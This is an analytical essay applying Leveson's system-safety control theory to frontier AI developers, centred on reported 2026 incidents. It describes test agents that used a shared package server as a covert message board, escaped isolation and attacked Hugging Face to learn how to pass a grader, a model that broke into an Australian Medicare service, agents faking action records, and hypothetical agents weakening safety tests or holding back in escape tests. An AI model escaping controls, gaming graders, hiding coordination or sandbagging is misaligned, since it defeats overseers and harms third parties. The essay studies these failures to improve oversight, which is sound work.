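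OpenAI disputes the implication that it cannot slow down. A spokesperson said "we pause training or hold back models when we need to", according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports this claim. The company also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring.

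Robinson is one witness, and people who resign in protest are not a fair sample of a company's staff. He was well placed to see how OpenAI prepared its launches, but a colleague on another team might describe a different culture. However, Jan Leike, then the company's head of alignment, had already made a similar charge, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. NASA's simulated authority suggests one way to use such departures. An outsider can't conclude much from a single resignation, but a company could track whether its safety teams keep their best people and still attract strong applicants.

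### Who can say no, and who has to listen?

For a frontier developer, the dispute over culture reduces to some fairly concrete questions, the first of which is who may stop a release. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that somebody there can, but not whether the safety staff could have done so if the executives had wanted to go ahead. If safety staff can stop a release only when senior managers agree, their role is closer to giving advice than to holding a veto. In frontier developers' published documents, Carlucci and colleagues found no named owner for the decision to pause or restrict a model.

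A formal safety body is not enough if people can bypass it. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises a 2025 *Atlantic* article about the period before OpenAI's directors briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. According to the article, the directors had found that he "had not been forthcoming" with them on several matters, including a breach of the protocols of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed releases. This is a second-hand account of an old dispute, and OpenAI may work differently now. The Navy addresses the same problem by withholding certification when evidence is missing, which makes skipped steps visible.

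Bad news also has to reach the person with the veto. If a concern must pass through four managers, and each passes on 80% of what they hear, only 41% of concerns reach the top (0.8⁴). A campaign for openness that got each manager to pass on 90% would raise this to 66%. Removing two of the managers from the route, without changing anyone's attitude, would raise it to 64%. The two remedies are about equally effective in this calculation, but the campaign has to change how four people behave and sustain that change, while shortening the route takes one decision. If all four managers face the same launch date, they may also hold back the same concerns, which would make a route that bypasses them more useful than calculated here.

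Finally, someone must be required to respond when a concern is raised. A developer could let a written objection from its evaluators suspend a release until a named person outside the product team answers it with evidence that others can check. This might go wrong in any of the four ways described in the NASA study. The second is probably the most likely. If the evaluators block too many harmless releases, the company will lose patience and take the power away. The third and fourth also matter, because an objection has no effect if the answer comes after the launch or changes nothing about it.

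The Navy's evidence rule is the hardest part to copy. An inspector can measure a pipe joint, and a developer can show that an interlock stopped all 3,000 attempted forbidden deletions. Nobody can yet produce evidence of that quality about a model's aims, so a release board that adopted the Navy's standard would have to refuse some permissions outright. The board would need enough standing in the company to keep refusing them after a competitor had granted them.

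## Were the AI agent incidents of 2026 component failures or control failures?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that month that its own models had breached outside organisations, and in September OpenAI apologised for its models getting into Australian government websites. OpenAI and outside researchers have published enough about the Hugging Face case to reconstruct much of what people knew and when.

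CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Leveson's method for investigating accidents. It applies STAMP after a loss, as STPA applies it before one. Investigators first identify the safety constraints that somebody should have enforced and draw the control structure as it was at the time. For each controller, they work out its responsibilities, its actions, its model of the process it controlled and the feedback it received. They assume that most people were trying to do their jobs well, so they look for why a bad decision seemed right at the time. They also look for problems that no single controller could detect, such as poor communication between teams, and they do not reduce the accident to one root cause or a person to blame.

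### How the Hugging Face intrusion developed

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to exploit a given weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI ran them without the hacking filters it uses in its products, to measure their full ability. It intended each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. But the agents could install software packages from a shared server.

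In its technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble to training runs in May. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the package server asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access.

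On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server. The next day, responders discovered that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, blocked the weakness and rebuilt the server. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon.

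Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, later studied the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI, a customer, contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about the company's own agents. The two companies compared evidence a day later and realised they were probably investigating the same intruder.

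### What each controller believed

OpenAI wanted to enforce at least three constraints: agents must not reach the internet, communicate with agents on other tasks, or interfere with systems outside their own task. OpenAI does not fully explain who was responsible for each, so the second column of this table is partly inference.

| Controller | Responsibility | Apparent belief | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
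| Designers of the test environment | Isolate the agents | Blocking direct connections was enough | Little monitoring of agents' reasoning in research runs |
| Internal team, late May | Report violations | Not public | Saw message board activity and internet access |
| On-call staff, 27 June | Stop dangerous activity | The run could continue | An alarm, and an investigation that found the message board |
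| Leaders of the incident response, 5–6 July | Contain the break-in | They had a compromised server to repair | Evidence of administrator control, but no clear picture of the message board |
| Automated graders in training | Reward the intended behaviour | A correct result came from honest work | Often only the result |

The biggest gap is between the third and fourth rows. Responders connected the activity to a message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. As with Boeing and the FAA, part of the organisation had information that another part needed, and passing it on would not have required progress in alignment research.

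The leaders' belief also helps explain the restart. If an outsider had broken into the server through one weakness, repairing it and removing the stolen access might have been enough. But the intruders were OpenAI's own test agents, and the company was about to launch more of them on the same kind of task. Some had trained during the weeks the earlier message board was in use.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) both emphasise these missed warnings. The June alarm supports this emphasis because it came two weeks before the attack. But the alarm of 19 July came six days after the attack had ended, so even a perfect response to it could not have protected Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already cut the agents off on 13 July without access to their reasoning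 or knowledge of their assignment.

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If staff took an hour to decide to stop the run, they would still have had at least 23 hours before the breach. OpenAI already knew the details of this attack when it made that claim, so the system may do worse against an attack that looks different.

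### Which parts failed?

Several parts failed in the ordinary sense. The package server had previously unknown flaws that gave agents powers they should not have had, and Hugging Face's dataset-processing software had two flaws. The test was also defective. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks cannot be completed in the intended way, and 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident.

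Those 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). Some of the unsolved tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, but much of the activity seems to have come from agents that had no honest way to succeed.

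The first message board, however, did not depend on a broken part. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login to install packages, and they used it to leave notes without exploiting any flaw. Wijk and colleagues understand that the server's makers did not explicitly design it to stop users from communicating. The login and the server both worked, but together they let the agents break the rule that they must work alone. This is a component-interaction accident like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, where the specification of one part also omitted a requirement for the whole system.

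Repairing parts didn't protect OpenAI for long either. The rebuilt server was running early on 6 July, and agents found another way to the internet in less than two days. OpenAI had good reason to close the first weakness, but the server was connected to other systems and the agents kept looking.

Communication between agents made each remaining weakness more dangerous. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out on its own. The probability that at least one succeeds is about 70% (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰), but on average only about one agent escapes. If that agent can post its method where the others will read it, all 1,200 can follow. The real chances are unknown, but the example suggests why keeping agents apart may have mattered more than fixing any particular flaw.

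### What depended on the agents' aims?

Poor control explains why nobody stopped the agents, but not why they attacked a company unrelated to their task. Their instructions said to use only the specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand quickly took part.

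Some agents hesitated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline.

The agents did have one important false belief. They thought the grader would check how they had obtained their answer, but OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check. Most of the agents had already worked out the answer from public code, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to pass the check they expected. An accurate process model makes a controller safer only if the controller's goal is acceptable. Correcting the agents' belief might have prevented the attack, but only because they would have known that they could cheat without it.

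Accounts differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI's account also emphasizes the search for solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, since many already believed their task was impossible. If they are right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' reason to investigate the grader. Neither explanation suggests that harming Hugging Face was itself a goal.

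The agents' behaviour probably came partly from training. OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on.

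This was also a control failure, because OpenAI was changing the model's behaviour without noticing an important effect. Better feedback could have alerted the company in time to pause. But it would still have needed a way to train a model that both persists at hard tasks and respects its limits, and the later shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that this remained difficult.

The agents' circumstances also affected their behaviour. In a test that OpenAI designed after the incident, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100, without retraining, when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave 12 of the 1,200 agents on the message board, and one note was enough to start the board.

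### Anthropic's tests and the Australian Medicare portal

Anthropic and Meta have also found that their AI systems hacked into places they should not have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest of Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations to April. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

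The misconfiguration was a failure in the ordinary sense, because the test environment did not do what its builders required. People will sometimes misconfigure tests, so a developer also needs a separate check that stops a test from reaching real organisations. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, more than two months after the first of these evaluations, which suggests that such a check was missing or did not work.

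How much the models' aims mattered depends on what the models believed. If a model mistook a real company for part of the exercise, it was doing roughly what its testers had asked. The case would then resemble the Navy's missile test, in which software followed a rule meant for combat and fired a live missile. If the model knew the company was real and continued anyway, the case is closer to the attack on Hugging Face, and correcting the configuration would not be enough.

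In the Medicare case, an experimental OpenAI model was being trained in June and had to find public spending per person on medicines for skin complaints in the Australian state of Victoria. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*, the model could not find the figures, so it gained non-public access to a Medicare statistics service, ran commands there and downloaded internal files and login details. OpenAI says the model did not reach patients' records.

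The service must have had some weakness, and the task may have had no answer that the model could find legitimately. Those are ordinary failures, and the missing control is easier to see from the dates. The model had held the login details for about two months when OpenAI learned of the access in August. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government, whose officials could replace those details, until September. In its apology of 28 September, OpenAI conceded that it should have shared its first findings sooner.

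The Medicare case is also stronger evidence about the agents' aims than the attack on Hugging Face, although it was much smaller. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been told to break into software as part of ExploitGym, so they might only have taken their assignment too far. The Medicare model went around an obstacle, as the agents with impossible tasks did, though nobody had asked it to break into anything. Securing hacking tests alone will not prevent cases like this one.

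### What OpenAI changed

In August, OpenAI announced many corrective measures, some already in place and others still in development. Most fall into three groups.

| Kind of measure | Main examples |
|---|---|
| More reliable parts | Repair or replace shared services; train models more on respecting limits and being honest; make the graders used in training more accurate |
| Tighter constraints | Restrict research runs to approved network destinations; put risky code behind two independent layers of isolation; set levels of misbehaviour at which staff must intervene in training |
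| Better feedback | Monitor reasoning and actions wherever models use tools; alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem; use AI agents to test the defences; check internal models for misalignment, not only public ones |

The training measures fit the first group only loosely. They improve a component's reliability if they make the model follow rules more often, but they address the alignment problem if they change how it responds when a rule prevents it from reaching its goal. OpenAI would need better evidence than fewer detected violations to know that training had changed this response.

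OpenAI also plans to clarify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. This change falls outside the three groups but may matter as much as any of them, because Carlucci and colleagues had found no named owner for such decisions in developers' public documents. Under the new rules, OpenAI expects the teams on call to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as the Navy's submarine programme does. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued even though the responders had found real violations.

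OpenAI identifies impossible tasks as a major cause, but surprisingly, its plan of action includes no step to remove them from tests or to give agents an approved way to report that a task cannot be done. Even a careful review would miss some impossible tasks, so a way to report them would still be useful. In Leveson's order of remedies, providing one would come before monitoring, because it removes one reason for agents to look for workarounds.

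The new controls had an early test on 20 September. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that an agent in a training run escaped its isolated environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. If the allegation is right, feedback that took days in July now took minutes, but the action that should follow it was still slow. OpenAI had said in August that it was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if staff did not respond to an alert.

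OpenAI then paused all training and testing in which its most capable models used tools, until it had stricter safeguards. A pause removes the hazard while it lasts, but it also stops the work OpenAI wants the models for.

### What the inquiries could still find out

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI told NPR that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

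The early warnings give some support to the state's claim of foreseeability. Its claim about culture needs different evidence, because the same decisions could have come from haste, confusion over responsibility or an honest misjudgement. The complaint also says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's August report says instead that the company's own alarm came first, on 19 July, although it needed information from Hugging Face to recognise the connection.

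According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly reported 27 of these incidents by the time of the suit. These were not 80 successful attacks, and nobody can calculate a rate without the number of test runs. But the public knows nothing about more than 50 of the incidents, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Hugging Face case was typical apart from its scale. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded more information, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

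The independent investigation could not settle these questions. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues examine the agents' conduct, but not its safeguards, its response or how the behaviour arose in training. They spent six days at the company and had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. They noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Some of the records were also unreliable, because about 7% of the agents' transcripts contained small-scale tests of a way to fake the record of their actions.

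METR had wanted a fuller inquiry to cover some of these gaps. The Decoder reports that the inquiry, which could take weeks or months, would trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the planned countermeasures would address the causes. It would still not cover the people in the control structure. OpenAI has not explained what the team that saw the message board in May did with the information, or who approved the restart on 7 July. Internal messages from those weeks could show whether staff misjudged the danger or thought they lacked the authority to stop the tests.

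## Does the control view connect unsolved alignment science with organisational practice?

Better control could have stopped OpenAI's agents before they reached Hugging Face, but it would not have removed their tendency to try. Writers on AI safety disagree about which matters more. Some think older industries have learned most of what AI developers need to know. Others think the main danger comes from a component that nobody can fully specify or inspect, and that good organisation cannot make up for this. Leveson's control view can connect the organisational problem with the scientific one only if it helps developers decide what to do while alignment remains unsolved.

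### Do the lessons already exist?

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, thinks AI developers have not yet learned what safety engineers know. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) adapts seven lessons from *Engineering a Safer World*.

| Leveson's lesson | Dobbe's advice for AI |
|---|---|
| High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Look for hazards in the whole system, not just the model |
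| Chains of events cannot explain complex accidents | Set constraints on people and institutions as well as software |
| Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk | State what the controller must achieve, affect, observe and understand |
| Operators' errors come from their environment | Keep the beliefs of designers, operators and affected people in line with one another |
| Reliable software can be unsafe | Include suppliers and cloud services in the hazard analysis |
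| Systems drift towards higher risk | Use audits, investigations and reporting systems to detect the drift |
| Blame is the enemy of safety | Make it safe for staff to share what needs fixing |

Most of Dobbe's examples involve AI that classifies people or drives cars. In one, Dutch authorities who used a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefits fraud. Some families lost their homes. Dobbe checks the system against Ashby's four conditions and finds that it met only one. It could affect people, but it relied on illegitimate inputs, took no account of what an accusation does to a family, and had no safeguards. A more accurate classifier would have accused fewer innocent families, but it would not have given those still accused a proper way to contest the accusation.

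Dobbe also describes a 2020 paper in which he and Deborah Raji argued that technical components alone cannot explain AI accidents. One of their cases was software that predicts crime. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal amounts of crime, but the police send 60% of their patrols to one of them. About 60% of arrests will then happen there, and a model trained on the arrests will recommend sending 60% of patrols there again. Nobody can find this problem by examining the model's calculations, because they correctly reflect the arrest data.

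Kroll and colleagues go further and reject questions about risk "from AI", as though AI were a disaster in itself. They also reject questions about hypothetical inventions, especially when these distract from how harm arises in real systems. They regard alignment work as raising the performance requirements for a component. They don't think a developer can avoid the problem of interactions by building one huge model, because such a model combines many components and human choices in a single part.

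They also warn developers against relying on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged the driver, although people who are not actively in control tend to become complacent. Kroll and colleagues say she served as a "moral crumple zone", meaning that she took the blame for the system's failure. An engineer who has to approve thousands of an AI agent's actions a day is in much the same position.

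The Hugging Face attack supports much of this, since poor control let it happen. But the agents also found a new way out after OpenAI had closed the first, which a faulty valve could not do. System safety analysts have no reason to ignore such behaviour, because the model is part of the system they are supposed to analyse. Kroll and colleagues are right that a good alignment score does not make a system safe, but this does not mean the model's aims matter little.

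### What do alignment researchers think is missing?

Some alignment researchers admire Leveson's book but doubt that it helps much with their own problem. She analyses systems with levels, such as companies made up of teams of people. Engineers can set constraints at each level because they can describe what happens there. A neural network has levels too. In an image-recognition network, early layers detect edges and later ones detect things like dogs' faces. But researchers have only the beginnings of a vocabulary for what happens inside an advanced language model, and no reliable way to constrain its middle layers. They mostly have to influence it through training incentives.

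These researchers can still describe their work in Leveson's terms. They want to make it possible to enforce one constraint, that the AI system tries to do what its operator wants. Other people could then build on that constraint. For example, a release board can forbid an agent from opening medical records, but the rule will work much better if the agent tries to follow rules. On this reading, alignment research would supply a missing part of the control structure. More pessimistic readers of the book doubt that constraints could restrain a system far more capable than people.

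OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model for long tasks that staff had begun to use inside the company. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's evaluations had missed, so the company paused access. Before restoring limited access, the company wrote new evaluations, improved the model's training and began to monitor whole sequences of actions. OpenAI took the episode as evidence for iterative deployment.

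The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, praised the pause but drew a different conclusion. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, he does not accept monitoring as a medium- or long-term solution if a developer knows that its models will get round restrictions to finish a task. He thinks iteration can work if the developer uses it to find the underlying problem, but not if it only patches each new symptom. Leveson makes a similar complaint about investigators who stop at the first broken part. But an engineer who finds the problem behind the broken part usually knows how to fix it, whereas an AI developer may not.

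thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, also criticises people at Anthropic who believe that their better operations will see them through because all the problems are ordinary ones. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%, according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Nobody can test that estimate, and it does not show which remedy would work. It does help explain why some researchers are not reassured by clearer job descriptions.

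Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. If alignment were solved, someone would still have to decide how capable a system to build.

Organisations cannot solve alignment by managing themselves better, because the science is missing, but they may still have useful things to do in the meantime. When nobody understood high-pressure boilers, for example, a factory owner could still have chosen a low-pressure engine.

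### Two hazards at one developer

Barrett and colleagues claim less for the control view. They leave alignment out of scope and hope at most to help designers recognise a system that nobody should build. In one of their scenarios, an operator orders an AI system to shut down, and the system complies only if the order does not interfere with its own goals. This describes how an alignment problem looks to an operator. But their detailed work leaves out the managers and regulators above the operator, as well as AI that changes its own training, so it does not test whether the control view connects that problem with the rest of the organisation.

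Dobbe is closer to this position than to that of Kroll and colleagues. He calls it naive to think that developers can apply his lessons straightforwardly to AI, and suggests that system safety might help people decide whether to use AI at all. The News reports that David Robinson, the former OpenAI employee who wants AI companies to learn from nuclear plants, also calls for a new science of keeping dangerous agents under control.

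Two hazards at an imaginary developer can test these positions. In one, a coding agent makes an unapproved change to a production system, the live software that customers depend on. In the other, the same agent writes safety tests for the developer's next model and deliberately makes them too easy. Ashby's conditions give very different results for the two.

| Condition | Changes to the production system | Safety tests for the next model |
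|---|---|---|
| Goal | No change goes live without approval | No test contains a deliberate weakness |
| Ability to act | A separate program holds the password and applies only approved changes | Staff can rewrite a weak test if they recognise it |
| Feedback | A log of every attempted change | The finished test, but not the agent's reason for writing it that way |
| Model of the process | Which programs can reach the live system | What the agent is aiming at |

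The developer can enforce the rule about the production system without knowing the agent's aims. To do so, the developer needs a barrier strong enough to withstand the agent's hacking, a person responsible for maintaining it, and managers who won't hand over the password when a deadline approaches. Dobbe's lessons apply directly here, and would apply equally to a malicious agent, provided the barrier held.

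Reviewing the safety tests is harder. Suppose the developer plants 100 known flaws in old tests, and its reviewers find 90. If the agent makes 20 honest mistakes a year and they resemble the planted flaws, about two will get past the reviewers. But an agent that wants to weaken the tests, and can predict what reviewers overlook, may get all 20 of its flaws past them. The reviewers found 90% of the planted flaws in both cases, so the developer can't tell from that score how many of the agent's flaws they will catch unless it also knows what the agent is aiming at.

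The organisation can still choose not to use the agent for this job. People can write the tests instead, or at least the ones that decide whether the next model goes ahead. This will be slower, and a company in a hurry may not like it, but it requires someone with the authority to refuse rather than a breakthrough in alignment. As Kroll and colleagues point out, permission to raise a concern is not enough to prevent an accident. The outcome depends on whether the organisation has agreed in advance to treat that concern as decisive or argues about it afresh each time.

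The same task can involve both hazards, because an approved change may still contain a deliberate weakness. An analyst therefore has to sort constraints rather than tasks by whether the developer can enforce them from outside the model.

OpenAI seems to divide its safeguards in roughly this way. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) said that the company relies heavily on isolation during training because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment. OpenAI thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access, and it isolates its own using restricted sandboxes, virtual machines and a network boundary that cuts off the whole cluster. As a model gains more access, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. This order is sensible, but it means OpenAI needs to know most about a model's aims once people are using it for real work, when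 restricting its access also makes it less useful.

OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from these barriers. These models may find weaknesses that human testers would miss, but if a model held back, the barrier would look stronger than it is. The result is convincing only if the developer has some reason to think the models tried their best, so a test of outside control can depend on alignment too.

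### Safety cases before a training run

OpenAI's earlier rule, in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, required safeguards during development if a model reached the Critical threshold, regardless of plans for release. The rule depended on what a model could already do, so someone had to notice that the model had crossed the threshold.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers write a safety case before frontier reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the safety case's reviewers would include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged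 a high-priority alert in time.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) already argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training as part of development. But a veto holds up a training run when nobody knows whether it is safe, because those who want to proceed must show that it is, as in the Navy's submarine programme.

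The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not use inside the company or public release. OpenAI acknowledges this limit. It also calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review to advance from one stage to the next.

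*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds significant limitations in the safety cases that alignment researchers have sketched. Training adds a further difficulty because the finished model does not exist before the training run. The developer can test the barriers around the run in advance, but it has to predict what the run will do to the model's aims.

Training in smaller steps is one way to reduce this problem. In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller ones to study the model's behaviour and gather more evidence of alignment. This works if the larger run continues the trend of the smaller ones, but much less well if the model's aims or abilities change suddenly.

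OpenAI's outside assessors show what evidence about aims might look like. In November it signed agreements with four groups, including Apollo Research, whose assessment is meant to complement the safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will examine:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their safeguards.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
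- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The last claim affects how much the second and third are worth. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% suspicion that a model would subvert its safeguards. If the tests and monitoring would detect such a model 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the suspicion to about 1% (0.01/0.91). If they would detect it only 20% of the time, the suspicion falls only to about 8% (0.08/0.98), so the same clean result should reassure the developer much less. A reviewer who wants to use the veto well therefore has to ask about the chance of detection first, and Astra's shorter reasoning makes that chance harder to establish.

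thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks full adoption of the proposal would put OpenAI miles ahead of where it is now, but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced intelligence. He worries about any method that works through a list of known risks. He would also count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it or the model strategically gave up. That change would be useful, because a blocked attempt tells the developer something about the model's aims as well as about the barrier.

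The proposal also asks for dissenting views. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an official devil's advocate had little effect when others saw the role as a formality. They think critics need independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety employees, two of whom, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had led the 2025 paper on monitoring models' reasoning. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that the three had been worried about models becoming harder to read. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. Neither outsiders nor the employees who would have to write the next dissent can be sure who is right.

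Managers can also weaken a safety case by changing its assumptions. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department changed core assumptions in its risk model after its own stress test showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates. About two and a half years later, rising rates forced the bank to sell bonds at a loss, which set off the bank run that destroyed it. A developer whose model fails its safety case might be similarly tempted to revise the estimate of how often its monitors catch bad behaviour. Someone other than the people who want to run the model should have to approve that revision.

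### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had tried to write a decision rule much earlier. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which says the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case.

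Such a rule is attractive because a company can commit to stopping without having solved alignment, and managers make that commitment before they know how much a particular pause would cost. But someone still has to judge whether a model has reached the level and whether the safeguards are adequate. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that Anthropic found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected. When a threshold is ambiguous, the company also needs a rule for doubtful cases, because the policy was meant to work without the science that could resolve them.

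Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February without the pause commitment. It requires a public safety roadmap, risk reports and outside reviews. AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026) says the risk reports are due every three to six months. These requirements give outsiders better feedback than they had before. However, the policy no longer requires a pause when safeguards are found to be inadequate, so more depends on the judgement of Anthropic's managers and on whether anyone outside can make them stop.

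In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

This argument could be right, but it depends on how much work would move to competitors. Suppose two developers each do half of the industry's work, and the careless one creates three times as much risk per unit of work. With the careful developer's risk per unit set at 1, the total is

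0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

If the careful developer pauses and a fraction f of its work moves to the other, the total becomes

3 × (0.5 + 0.5f)

This is less than 2 if f is below one third, so a pause reduces the total risk in this example unless at least a third of the work moves. The calculation leaves out effects in both directions. Competitors might follow a pause, or the careful company might fall too far behind to do useful safety research on the most capable models.

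thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless. That goes too far, since a promise can influence a company for years even if it eventually abandons it. But a company that can rewrite its own rule is not under the same kind of constraint as a submarine builder who needs the Navy's certificate. Anthropic had published three further versions of the policy by 26 May. Frequent revision could mean that it was learning, or that its rules were drifting under pressure, and the number of versions does not show which.

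Companies can also pause without a rule requiring it. OpenAI did so in September, and Anthropic later delayed the early training of new advanced models by six weeks, for reasons it says were unrelated to any safety incident. These pauses were real sacrifices, but nobody outside the companies could have counted on them beforehand.

On 30 November, Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that, to address the competition problem, OpenAI wants all leading developers to agree on capability thresholds and show sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor their models. The proposal links alignment science to a decision more directly than Anthropic's old policy did, because a developer that had not worked out how to monitor its models would have to wait.

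To locate the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th token that actually appeared in a text of N tokens, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. Lower perplexity is better. The measure is precise, but it doesn't directly measure danger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

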